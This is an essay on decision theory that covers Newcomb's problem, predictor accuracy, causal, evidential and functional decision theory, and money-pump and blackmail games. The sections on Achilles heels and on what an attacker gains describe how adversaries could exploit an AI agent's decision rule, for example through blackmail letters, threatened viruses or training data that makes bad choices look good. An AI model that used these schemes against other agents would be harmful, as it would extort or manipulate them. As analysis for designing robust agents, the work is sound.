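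The possibility of a trick can favour taking one box or both, depending on how the trick works. One participant said that he would take one box because he suspected a trick. A magician who seems to have predicted the choice may instead be able to slip the million into the box, or remove it, after seeing what the person does. The choice then causes the box to be full or empty, so even a causal decision theorist should take one box. But if a con man never puts any money in the opaque box, taking only that box earns nothing.

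An agent that considers these explanations can look for evidence that distinguishes them, for example by asking for the opaque box to be locked in a room that nobody enters, but it has no reason to check if it is already certain that the predictor is genuine. Another participant replied that nobody was proposing to build an AI that could not recognise a con man, and that Omega is an idealised test of decision theories. He added that an algorithm that might determine the future of the universe should not break down in unusual cases. The same concern is a reason not to make the algorithm certain that Omega is genuine.

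### Why a hit rate is not enough

Suppose that 90 per cent of a population take one box, and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, but its forecast does not vary with the choice. In the notation above, a and b are both 1, so their difference is 0. The opaque box always contains the million, and anyone who takes both boxes also gets the visible sum, so even an evidential reasoner should take both.

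An agent that uses the hit rate as if it were q miscalculates its payoffs. With $1,000 in the transparent box, it expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, when the true payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. The error arises because the hit rate is an average over one-boxers, whom the predictor always gets right, and two-boxers, whom it always gets wrong.

In this population, a 90 per cent hit rate is compatible with any difference between a and b from 0 to about 0.89. At the upper end, the predictor identifies every two-boxer and eight out of nine one-boxers. The hit rate alone therefore does not show which choice an evidential reasoner should make.

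The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out this ambiguity in 1975. He argued that a high overall hit rate does not determine the solution to Newcomb's problem, because the evidential calculation needs the predictor's accuracy for each choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that the natural reading of the problem already requires the predictor to be accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. That is a reasonable way to specify a puzzle, but a system that meets a real predictor may have only the predictor's record to go on, and will need to know how many people in that record made each choice.

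This matters even if the record is flawless. Suppose Omega has correctly predicted 95 one-boxers and 5 two-boxers. The rule of succession gives an estimated accuracy of 96/97 for one-boxers but only 6/7 for two-boxers, because the record contains so few of them. The difference between a and b is then about 0.85, which is too small to justify leaving behind $900,000. If the record contained 50 of each, the difference would be about 0.96 and an evidential reasoner would take one box.

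A predictor can also be accurate about people in general but inaccurate about a particular agent. One forum user imagined a predictor that asks people what they will do and believes them. It might do better than chance, since some people are honest, but the best response is to promise to take one box and then take both. Neal rules this out by requiring that, given the participant's choice, nothing else the participant knows should change the probability that the forecast is right. This includes private knowledge, such as having hated a course on decision theory, and knowledge of how the predictor works.

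According to *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020), the best choice depends heavily on how strongly the agent believes that the predictor knows more about the agent's decision system than the agent does. An agent that knows a lot about itself may find this hard to believe. If it does not believe this at all, the paper's analysis favours taking both boxes.

The sums of money may also affect the predictor's accuracy. *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* argues that people become harder to predict as they approach the point where they would switch from one choice to the other. At that point, the choice may depend on random noise, which no simulation could forecast. If that is right, a predictor that was accurate with $1,000 in the transparent box may be less accurate with $900,000, which would tempt many more people. An evidential reasoner would also need greater accuracy to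 one-box at the higher sum.

### Why evidence cannot correct certainty

A predictor's accuracy is something an agent could normally learn by watching it. It becomes a built-in assumption if the designer makes it certain. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor never errs, and E some new evidence. Bayes' rule gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and the second term in the brackets disappears. The top and bottom of the fraction are now the same, so P(H | E) is 1 for any evidence that is possible under H. H rules out errors, so if the agent sees one, P(E | H) is 0, the fraction becomes 0/0, and the rule gives no answer. The system's next step then depends on how its programmer handled division by zero.

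Now suppose that the agent gives a credence of 0.999 to H, the hypothesis that the predictor never errs, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that it errs one time in five. The agent expects an accuracy of 0.9998, so with $900,000 in the transparent box it takes one box, just as the certain agent does. Then it sees the predictor make a mistake and trusts what it saw. By Bayes' theorem, its credence in H falls from 0.999 to (0 × 0.999) / (0 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.001) = 0 after this single error. It now expects an accuracy of 0.8 and takes both boxes.

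Real observations are rarely so reliable. Suppose each report the agent receives has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A report of an error then has a probability of 0.01 if the predictor is infallible, and 0.206 (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) if it errs one time in five. The agent's credence in H falls to about 0.98 after one such report, 0.70 after two and 0.10 after three.

The certain agent can update on these reports without dividing by zero, because H allows false reports. But it treats every report as false, so its credence stays at 1 however many it receives. If it is also learning how reliable its sources are, it will conclude that they are getting worse, and it may stop trusting them about other matters on which they were right. The thought experiment called Bomb goes further by showing the agent, before it chooses, strong evidence that the predictor has erred.

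An agent can avoid the problem by estimating the accuracy from experience instead of choosing between fixed hypotheses. After 100 correct forecasts, the rule of succession gives 0.990. If the next five forecasts are all wrong, it gives 101/107, or about 0.944, and an evidential agent will no longer leave $900,000 behind. (For simplicity, this assumes that the accuracy is the same for both choices.)

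People sometimes lose confidence in things they were certain of, for example when they learn that they were drugged while doing a calculation. Talbott (2015) argues in *A non-probabilist principle of higher-order reasoning* that this can be rational. He proposes that agents adjust their confidence in a belief to fit evidence about the reliability of the process that produced it, even when the belief is about the laws of logic. He calls this principle non-probabilist because the usual rules of probability do not allow such a revision.

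A system could follow a principle like Talbott's, but its designer would have to add it to Bayes' rule and decide when it should take priority. Replacing a credence of 1 with 0.999 from the start would be easier, but that works only for certainties the designer knows about. An additional principle might still help with certainties that nobody realised they had written in.

### Whether perfection changes the right choice

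In the evidential calculation, 1 is just another value of the accuracy q. Raising q from 0.99 to 1 adds $10,000 to the value of one-boxing and takes $10,000 from the value of two-boxing, as does raising it from 0.60 to 0.61. But many people feel that an infallible predictor is a special case. If the forecast is certain to match the choice, an agent can't end up with $1,001,000 or with nothing, and it seems pointless to consider those outcomes.

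Philosophers have debated the case of a perfect predictor for decades, in works such as *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (Hubin and Ross, 1985) and *Infallible predictors* (1988). Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, takes "infallible" to mean certainly correct on this occasion. He argues that it is irrational to think infallibility in this sense makes a difference, and that the belief reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion.

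His conclusion is most awkward for people who would take both boxes if q were 0.99 but only one if q were 1. They would take both at 0.99 because the choice does not affect what is in the boxes. That remains true if the forecast is certain to be correct, just as looking under the cup does not let the friend's guess influence the coin. The forum post *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* gives a related reason for studying the perfect case, which is that one can make the original predictor as accurate as one likes without changing the nature of the problem. If the right choice is the same at 0.99, 0.999 and every higher accuracy below 1, it would be strange for it to change at 1.

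The claim that the predictor *could not err* is harder to dismiss. If the forecast would have been different had the agent chosen differently, the causal theorist can no longer hold the contents of the box fixed while comparing the two choices. The philosopher Terence Horgan, whose work *against newcomb* describes in detail, set out two arguments about what is in the agent's power:

- **For two boxes:** The opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it is empty, the agent has the power to get $1,000 or nothing. In either case, it can do better by taking both.
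- **For one box:** The agent knows that the forecast will match its choice, so it lacks the power to make the forecast wrong. It has the power to take one box and get $1,000,000, or to take both and get $1,000. It can do better by taking one.

Two-boxers hold the contents of the box fixed and let the accuracy of the forecast vary, while one-boxers do the opposite. Horgan wanted to defend one-boxing but could not show that it was the only rational choice. He concluded that Newcomb's problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rationality conflict. The same conflict arises when the prediction is only extremely likely to match the choice, as in Horgan's version of the standard problem, so his arguments give little support to the idea that a perfect predictor is a special case.

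Neal offers a better reason to treat very high accuracy differently, which is that it may indicate how the predictor works. He argues that a predictor could do moderately well from statistical patterns in how people choose, but could become almost perfect only by simulating their thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious and has the same experiences as the real one, someone facing the boxes cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics, but only one if it simulates people.

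This is compatible with the argument from small changes in accuracy, which assumes that the predictor keeps working in the same way. Neal's participant changes their mind because the choice may now have a different effect. Neal's argument depends on a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind is defined by what a system does, not what it is made of. It also requires the simulated person to care how much money the real one gets. A system that assumes q = 1 skips these questions because it represents only the predictor's accuracy, not how the predictor achieves it.

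### Whether the problem makes sense

Some philosophers think that nobody could face Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation could satisfy everything people naturally take the problem to mean. *Against Newcomb* goes further and claims that it is irrational to believe that one is facing it. On this view, an agent can know that the forecast will match its choice only if it knows both the forecast and the choice, or knows of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism settles the choice whatever the agent thinks, the agent has no decision to make, but if deliberation can still change the choice, the agent cannot know that the forecast will match.

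The last step is doubtful. One can know that Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators will agree before either has done the sum. Similarly, an agent could know that a predictor has run an exact copy of its reasoning without knowing what that reasoning will conclude.

Evidential and causal reasoners can disagree even when the predictor is imperfect. Neal describes predictors that use only today's technology and are accurate enough to make the two recommendations conflict. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that people face Newcomb's problem as long as they believe that someone has predicted their choice. An AI system that falsely believed this could therefore face the problem in a world without predictors.

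Maitzen and Wilson have a different objection, which applies however accurate the predictor is. An agent that finds two boxes and has no idea that a prediction was involved should obviously take both. To face Newcomb's problem, the agent has to believe that someone has predicted how many boxes it will take in certain circumstances. Those circumstances must include its believing that such a prediction was made, and the content of that belief has to be spelled out in the same way. The description never ends, so Maitzen and Wilson conclude that nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

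They consider the reply that one can drop the prediction and give only the probability of each outcome conditional on each choice. They answer that the probabilities conditional on one-boxing exist only if the agent gives one-boxing a probability above zero. A rational agent would give it such a probability only if it already accepted those conditional probabilities, and it can accept them only if they exist.

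Zero probabilities do pose a problem, but Maitzen and Wilson show only that the agent's beliefs about its choice and about the predictor depend on each other, which does not make them contradictory. An agent can consistently give one-boxing a probability of one half and expect the predictor to be 99 per cent accurate. A description can also refer to itself without being infinitely long. A pollster can forecast how people will vote once they have read the forecast, and a programmer can run one copy of a program, fill the two boxes according to what it did, and then give them to another copy.

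Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, think that the problem is understandable but combines two different games. Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. One can write their joint probability in two ways:

- P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y). The predictor controls how its guess depends on the choice, and the agent controls the probability of each choice. Wolpert and Benford call the person who reasons in this way Fearful. If the predictor is perfect, Fearful should take one box.
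- P(y, g) = P(y | g) P(g). The predictor controls the probability of each guess, and the agent makes its choice independent of the guess. Wolpert and Benford call this person Realist. Realist should take both boxes.

Each game has a clear answer, but nobody can play both at once. Suppose the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time about each choice, and the agent decides by tossing a fair coin. The agent then takes both boxes 80 per cent of the time when the predictor has guessed two-boxing, but only 20 per cent of the time when it has guessed one-boxing. The choice is therefore correlated with the guess, whereas Realist assumed the two were independent. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that perfect prediction is a "red herring".

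They also argue that nothing in their analysis would change if the "prediction" came after the choice. Fearful would then worry that the predictor could see his choice, and Realist would assume that he could hide his completely.

This solution is weak because few two-boxers reason like Realist. Neal objects that a guess independent of the choice shows no skill at prediction, and that this skill is what defines the problem. Causal decision theorists accept that the guess and the choice are correlated but think only causation should matter, so specifying the game more carefully does not settle the disagreement.

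The predictor's accuracy affects how much money Fearful makes, even if Wolpert and Benford are right that it has nothing to do with the paradox. Another version of their paper, also called *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, gives his expected payoff with a separate accuracy for each choice, and notes that he should take one box if both accuracies are high enough. With $900,000 in the transparent box, he still needs to know whether the predictor is right 80 or 99 per cent of the time.

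## Assumptions about what a choice is connected with

An agent that knows a predictor's exact accuracy still needs a rule for using that information. CDT compares options as if the state of the world were independent of the choice, whereas EDT takes every correlation with the choice into account. A designer can build in either rule, but for each there is a game in which an agent that follows it loses money. These games are more informative than Newcomb's problem because the agent could refuse to hand over any money. If it applied its own theory at an earlier time, it would also decide to refuse.

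### Buying a box that is probably empty

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game in which a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right, and the buyer has no random method of choosing whose outcome she could not predict.

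Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that she predicted he would buy B1, B2 or neither. B1 contains money if she predicted B2 or neither, which has probability p₂ + p₀. Likewise, B2 contains money with probability p₁ + p₀. Since the three credences add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. CDT multiplies this probability by $3 without first supposing that the buyer chooses that box. At least one box is therefore worth $1.50 or more to him, at least $0.50 above its price, so he buys one.

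Whichever box he buys, there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller foresaw his choice and left that box empty. The box contains an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses $0.25 on average. According to EDT, he should buy nothing.

The buyer can work this out in advance. He can accept that whichever box he buys will probably be empty, but CDT requires him to evaluate B1 and B2 separately, and at least one of them still seems worth more than its price. After paying, he knows which box he chose, cuts his estimate of its contents to $0.75 and regrets the purchase. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that no other choice would have got him more money, but this buyer could have kept his dollar.

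If the seller's accuracy is q, the buyer's average result is $3 × (1 − q) − $1. On average, he loses $1 if she is always right, breaks even if she is right two times in three, and gains $0.20 if she is right 60 per cent of the time. Under CDT he should buy in every case, because the argument that one box is worth at least $1.50 does not depend on q.

A less accurate seller can still make a profit if she is right more than half the time and puts slightly more than $2 in each box she expects the buyer to leave. Suppose she is right 55 per cent of the time and uses $2.10. The buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the one he buys contains an average of about $0.95 (0.45 × $2.10). Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against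 human players.

The seller can also make the loss certain. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats that purchase as an event to forecast, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. Paying $0.20 to avoid that loss looks worthwhile to him, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of transactions that each look acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. An evidential reasoner who expected to switch to CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the problem is the rule used to choose on Tuesday.

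### How causal theorists reply

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that this argument uses the buyer's credences from before the buyer began deliberating. On the version of CDT Schwarz prefers, an option must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when the buyer's leanings have become evidence about the prediction.

Suppose the buyer is nearly certain he will take B1, and that the seller, when wrong, predicts the other box. The chance of containing money is then about 25 per cent for B1 and 75 per cent for B2. Net of the price, B1 is worth about −$0.25 and B2 about $1.25, so he starts to prefer B2. As he becomes more confident that he will take B2, B1 looks better. He is indifferent between the boxes only when he thinks he is equally likely to take either, and then each seems worth $0.50 more than it costs.

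Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes an average profit of $0.50. He does better than an evidential reasoner who buys nothing, and he has no reason to pay on Monday.

The buyer's profit depends on being unpredictable, however, and a machine may be predictable. Suppose the buyer is a deterministic program that reaches an even balance between the boxes and then picks B1 because it comes first in the alphabet. A seller with a copy of the code can run it, see the result and leave B1 empty. Schwarz accepts that no choice or state of indecision is stable if the seller can foresee how the tie will break. He finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but he can also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here. A programmer can't leave the question open, because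 the program has to do something.

Other causal theorists require a *ratifiable choice*, one that still looks best when the agent supposes it will choose it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. If he supposes he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he supposes he will buy neither, both probably contain money, so buying one looks better.

Tossing a fair coin to choose a box would be ratifiable if the seller could not predict how it would land. But she could still predict that the buyer would toss it and respond by leaving both boxes empty, and then no option would be ratifiable. She could also watch him and remove the money if he takes out a coin. In that version, tossing the coin *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT tells him to choose a box without it, and he faces the original game again.

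Better credences will not help the buyer either. Whatever he believes about the prediction, the probabilities that the two boxes contain money add up to at least 1, so at least one box will seem worth buying. He can avoid buying only if he doesn't settle on a single probability for each box. Suppose he considers two possibilities, one in which B1 has a 25 per cent chance of containing money and one in which B2 has that chance, and judges each option by its lowest expected value. Buying either box then has a value of −$0.25, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so yields an extra $1,000 under every probability he considers.

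Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as one of the more promising ways to modify CDT. But if the seller is a fraud who tosses a coin to decide which box to fill, a buyer who stays cautious gives up an average profit of $0.50.

A causal theorist might also say that some problems defeat every agent. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) proves a result of this kind by evidential standards. A predictor knows what probability an agent gives to choosing each of n boxes, and puts the prize in a box that the agent gives a probability of at most 1/n. Before choosing, the agent must therefore give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, or one half when there are two boxes, to picking a box it knows to be empty. But unlike the buyer, who can keep his money, Hoang's agent has to choose a box.

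Oesterheld and Conitzer call their game a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory (CDT). That description is accurate for a predictable machine that compares its options using fixed credences and then acts. Causal theorists who reject that procedure can reply in more ways, but most of their replies depend on the agent being able to surprise the seller.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

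Evidential reasoners have long faced a different objection, based on an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99 per cent of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1 per cent of those without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agent does not know whether it has the lesion.

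Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion. The chance of avoiding cancer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206 for smokers and 0.794 for non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking is therefore worth $206,000 + $1,000 = $207,000 and abstaining is worth $794,000, so the agent should abstain. A causal theorist replies that the agent gives up $1,000 for nothing, since abstaining cannot remove a lesion.

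Even a weak correlation will make an agent that counts every correlation give up smoking. Abstaining comes out ahead whenever the lesion is more common among smokers than among non-smokers by more than about a tenth of a percentage point ($1,000 divided by $980,000), a difference that most doctors would ignore.

An evidential theorist can point out that people who abstain from smoking live longer on average, just as people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the cases differ. A causal reasoner would gladly commit in advance to one-boxing but would see no point in committing not to smoke, because the commitment would not change whether it has the lesion.

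Eells's tickle defence, which made EDT favour two boxes in Newcomb's problem, also makes it favour smoking. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, an agent that notices the craving already has all the evidence that smoking would provide. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning. Let C be having the lesion, A the act of smoking, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. The lesion affects the act only through T, so:

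P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

It follows that, once the agent knows T, smoking tells it nothing more about the lesion:

P(C | A and T) = P(C | T)

Suppose that 90 per cent of people with the agent's craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. The chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 whatever the agent does. Smoking is worth $109,000 and abstaining $108,000, so smoking is now the better choice under EDT, as it is under CDT.

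Besides self-knowledge, the defence requires that the lesion affect the agent's choice only through the agent's desires. Eells assumed that the common cause would not significantly affect how the agent reaches decisions. If the lesion made people reason badly instead of making them crave cigarettes, knowing their own desires would not be enough.

Self-knowledge may also fail to settle a choice when expecting to take either option makes the other look better. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he will come for her tomorrow, and he has already predicted where she will be. She assigns a value of 10 to surviving and -1 to fleeing to Aleppo. A simple evidential reasoner stays, because Death will probably find her in either city and staying avoids the trip. A causal reasoner prefers whichever option she does not expect to take.

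Khan examines Simon Huttegger's version of the tickle defence, in which the agent keeps revising its probabilities as it leans towards one act or another. In Newcomb's problem, this process always leads an evidential reasoner to take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, the result depends on exactly how the agent's self-knowledge develops during deliberation, so the defence does not reliably reconcile EDT with CDT.

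Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone in the thought experiment followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The agent's statistics must therefore come from people who make decisions differently, and the agent must be unaware of this.

That is a good reason not to use the case as a refutation of EDT, but a real system that learns from records of human behaviour could still make the mistake of assuming that the correlations in them apply to its own choices. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* suggests that someone could exploit this mistake. Training data that made a bad choice appear to go with good outcomes might lead an evidential agent to make almost any choice.

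An agent can also create a misleading correlation through its own behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it must then pay $1,000 for a medical check. If the agent almost always takes $1, then whenever it takes $100, a cosmic ray is the cause. Taking $100 therefore seems to mean a net loss of $900, so the agent takes $1. Its records are accurate and will stay accurate as long as it keeps acting on them. A causal reasoner would take the $100 and would not need the check.

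### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail avoids the confusion in the smoking lesion. "XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He sends a letter explaining all this only if exactly one of the following is true:

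- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

When the letter arrives, an evidential reasoner pays. If the predictor is infallible, paying means the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, while not paying means it has termites and she loses $1,000,000.

Paying does nothing to protect the house. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 houses with such rumours have termites. If all 1,000 owners are the kind who pay, the predictor writes to the 990 whose houses are sound and collects $990,000. If they all refuse, he writes to the 10 with termites and collects nothing. Before any letter arrives, an evidential reasoner can see that a policy of paying costs an average of $990 and has no effect on the risk of termites. She would commit herself to refusing if she could, but once she has the letter, according to EDT she should pay.

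The tickle defence worked for the smoking lesion because the agent could learn from the craving everything that smoking would reveal. No fact about the homeowner's desires can give her all the information that her choice would, because the letter concerns what she actually does, and an infallible predictor never gets that wrong. Even if she knows herself well enough to be 99.9 per cent sure that she will pay, refusing would still mean that she has termites.

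Ratifiability does not help either. Supposing that she will pay makes her confident that the house is sound, but EDT still evaluates refusal on the assumption that the house has termites, so paying still looks best. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2017), the modifications that allow EDT to smoke do not avoid this problem.

One exception is an agent that assigns a probability of exactly zero to paying. It cannot evaluate paying, so it refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only if someone else has identified the right action and made the agent certain of taking it. The agent would also be relying on a certainty that no evidence can correct.

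Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor for simplicity and leave the fallible case as an exercise. Suppose that the prior chance of termites is r, and that the predictor forecasts her response correctly with probability q, whichever response she gives and whether or not there are termites. Given the letter, the probability of termites is:

- **If she pays:** r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q]
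- **If she refuses:** rq / [rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)]

An evidential reasoner with no further self-knowledge multiplies the difference by $1,000,000 and pays if the result is more than $1,000. With r = 0.01, the results are:

| Predictor accuracy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Apparent benefit of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 8.3% | about $82,000 |
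| 0.6 | 0.67% | 1.5% | about $8,200 |
| 0.51 | 0.96% | 1.04% | about $790 |

She stops paying only when the predictor's accuracy falls below about 51.3 per cent. A predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time collects about $600 on average from each owner of this kind, compared with $990 if he is never wrong.

The tickle defence can work, however, if the predictor is fallible. Suppose he bases his forecast entirely on the homeowner's personality, and she knows herself and his methods well enough to tell that he forecast she would pay. The letter then means that the house is sound whether or not she pays, so she keeps her $1,000. If she can tell that he forecast a refusal, the letter means that there are termites, and paying will not remove them. With an infallible predictor, she cannot know the forecast without also knowing what she will do.

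A causal reasoner refuses to pay at any level of accuracy, because paying cannot affect the termites. FDT also refuses, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think that theories of its kind would decline to buy a box from the seller. An FDT agent can connect its choice to a prediction without connecting it to termites if its model of what depends on its algorithm is correct. If the model is wrong, the agent could fail to connect its choice to the prediction or wrongly connect it to the termites.

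### What an attacker gains

The predictor in Newcomb's problem gives away at least $1,000 each time, so nobody makes money by offering it. But the seller and the letter-writer both expect a profit, so they have a reason to look for agents that will fall for their schemes.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an early version of XOR blackmail in which the victim is an AI system that trades shares. The system assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly sends the same kind of message, demanding $100 million. The expected cost of the scandal is only $600,000, but an evidential agent will pay $100 million in the 99.6 per cent of cases where there is no scandal. If the system were known to refuse, the researcher would earn nothing and have no reason to write.

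The paper also gives an example in which causal reasoning puts an agent at a disadvantage. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal agent pays. The researcher can see this in the agent's code, so he knows the threat is safe to make.

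A causal reasoner can be attacked without a predictor. A variant of the smoking lesion in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* uses only a correlation. Smoking yields $1 without the lesion and −$1 with it, and not smoking yields nothing. More than 75 per cent of smokers have the lesion, and more than 75 per cent of non-smokers do not. A causal agent that begins with a 40 per cent credence that it has the lesion expects to gain $0.20 from smoking, so it smokes.

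The agent has now learned that it is a smoker, and its credence that it has the lesion rises to, say, 80 per cent. Someone offers it a bet that pays $0.50 if it has the lesion and costs $1.50 if it does not. The bet has an expected value of 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $1.50 = $0.10, so the agent accepts. If it has the lesion, it loses $1 from smoking and wins $0.50 on the bet. If it does not, it gains $1 from smoking and loses $1.50 on the bet. Either way, it ends up $0.50 poorer.

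Neal argues that the version of this problem with a predictor instead of a lesion could arise only if the predictor simulated the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. He thinks CDT would then lead to a sensible decision, once the agent had resolved any instability in its preferences. If he is right, the case is less of a threat to humans than to software, which an attacker may be able to copy and run.

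The attacks also differ in what the victim has to believe. The causal buyer has to believe only that at least one box contains money, not that the seller predicts accurately. The evidential homeowner has to trust the letter. If she trusts it completely, the attack works even if the sender cannot predict anything and mails the same letter to every house on the street.

An attacker who does not know which assumption a system relies on can try both schemes and repeat the one that works. A causal reasoner will buy a box and ignore the letter, while an evidential reasoner will pay in response to the letter but will not buy a box.

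## Commitments that rest on a false premise

An FDT agent turns down the seller's boxes and ignores the blackmailer's letter. The same reasoning can make it keep to a plan after it observes that doing so will lose it money or even its life. If the agent chose the plan because of a false premise, those observations may be its only evidence of the mistake, and it has already decided not to act on them.

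### Plans that come to cost the agent something

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the sums and the predictor's rule are standard, but the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Whatever it sees, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so CDT and EDT both recommend two-boxing. FDT still recommends one-boxing, and if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about each kind of agent, one-boxers end up far richer on average. But one in every hundred of them sees that the million is missing and leaves with nothing if it keeps to its plan.

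*Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Suppose she values her survival at $1,000,000 and he can predict perfectly whether she will pay. Being someone who will pay is then worth $999,000 to her, compared with nothing if she is someone who won't. But once she is in town, she is safe whether or not she pays.

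In *counterfactual mugging*, the predictor Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying can only lose the agent $100. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has already received the ride she is paying for, an agent that pays Omega has received nothing and knows that it never will.

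An updateless agent takes one box and pays both the driver and Omega, because it follows the plan it would have judged best beforehand. This lets others rely on it. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) compared an agent without this ability to a government that cannot sign treaties because nobody trusts it to honour them once they become inconvenient.

Each plan depends on a factual premise, for example, that the driver can read people or that the coin is fair. It also depends on the contested premise that an agent should judge its act by the odds it faced before it learned the outcome.

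### A visible bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb to show where the contested premise can lead. The last person in the universe, whose choices nobody will ever predict again, must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions, simulated her to forecast which box she would choose. The predictor would put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right, and otherwise leave it empty. The predictor left her a note explaining that the forecast was Right, so the bomb is in Left.

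According to CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, but according to FDT, she should take Left. If her algorithm produced the answer "Left", the simulation would have produced it too, the predictor would not have planted a bomb, and she would have saved $100. MacAskill objects that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility.

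FDT's defenders reply that the case almost never arises. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that someone who would take Left will virtually never find a bomb there, and will nearly always keep both her life and her $100. It quotes a comparison with people who call the passengers on a crashed plane stupid for boarding it. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, makes a similar point about a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. He thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how agents get into it, and should judge a plan by its results across all the situations that process could produce.

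The passengers did not know that their plane would crash, but the person in Bomb sees the bomb and can still walk away. If she doesn't, she is more like a passenger in a falling plane who refuses a parachute because people who refuse parachutes get cheaper tickets.

An agent that judges plans in advance can still use evidence, as in Dai's urn example. MacAskill suggests that judging plans this way would make someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches choose avocado even after learning that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that, even by her earlier beliefs, the best plan was to eat whichever she turned out to like. In Bomb, the best plan disregards what the agent sees only because the predictor responded to the plan itself.

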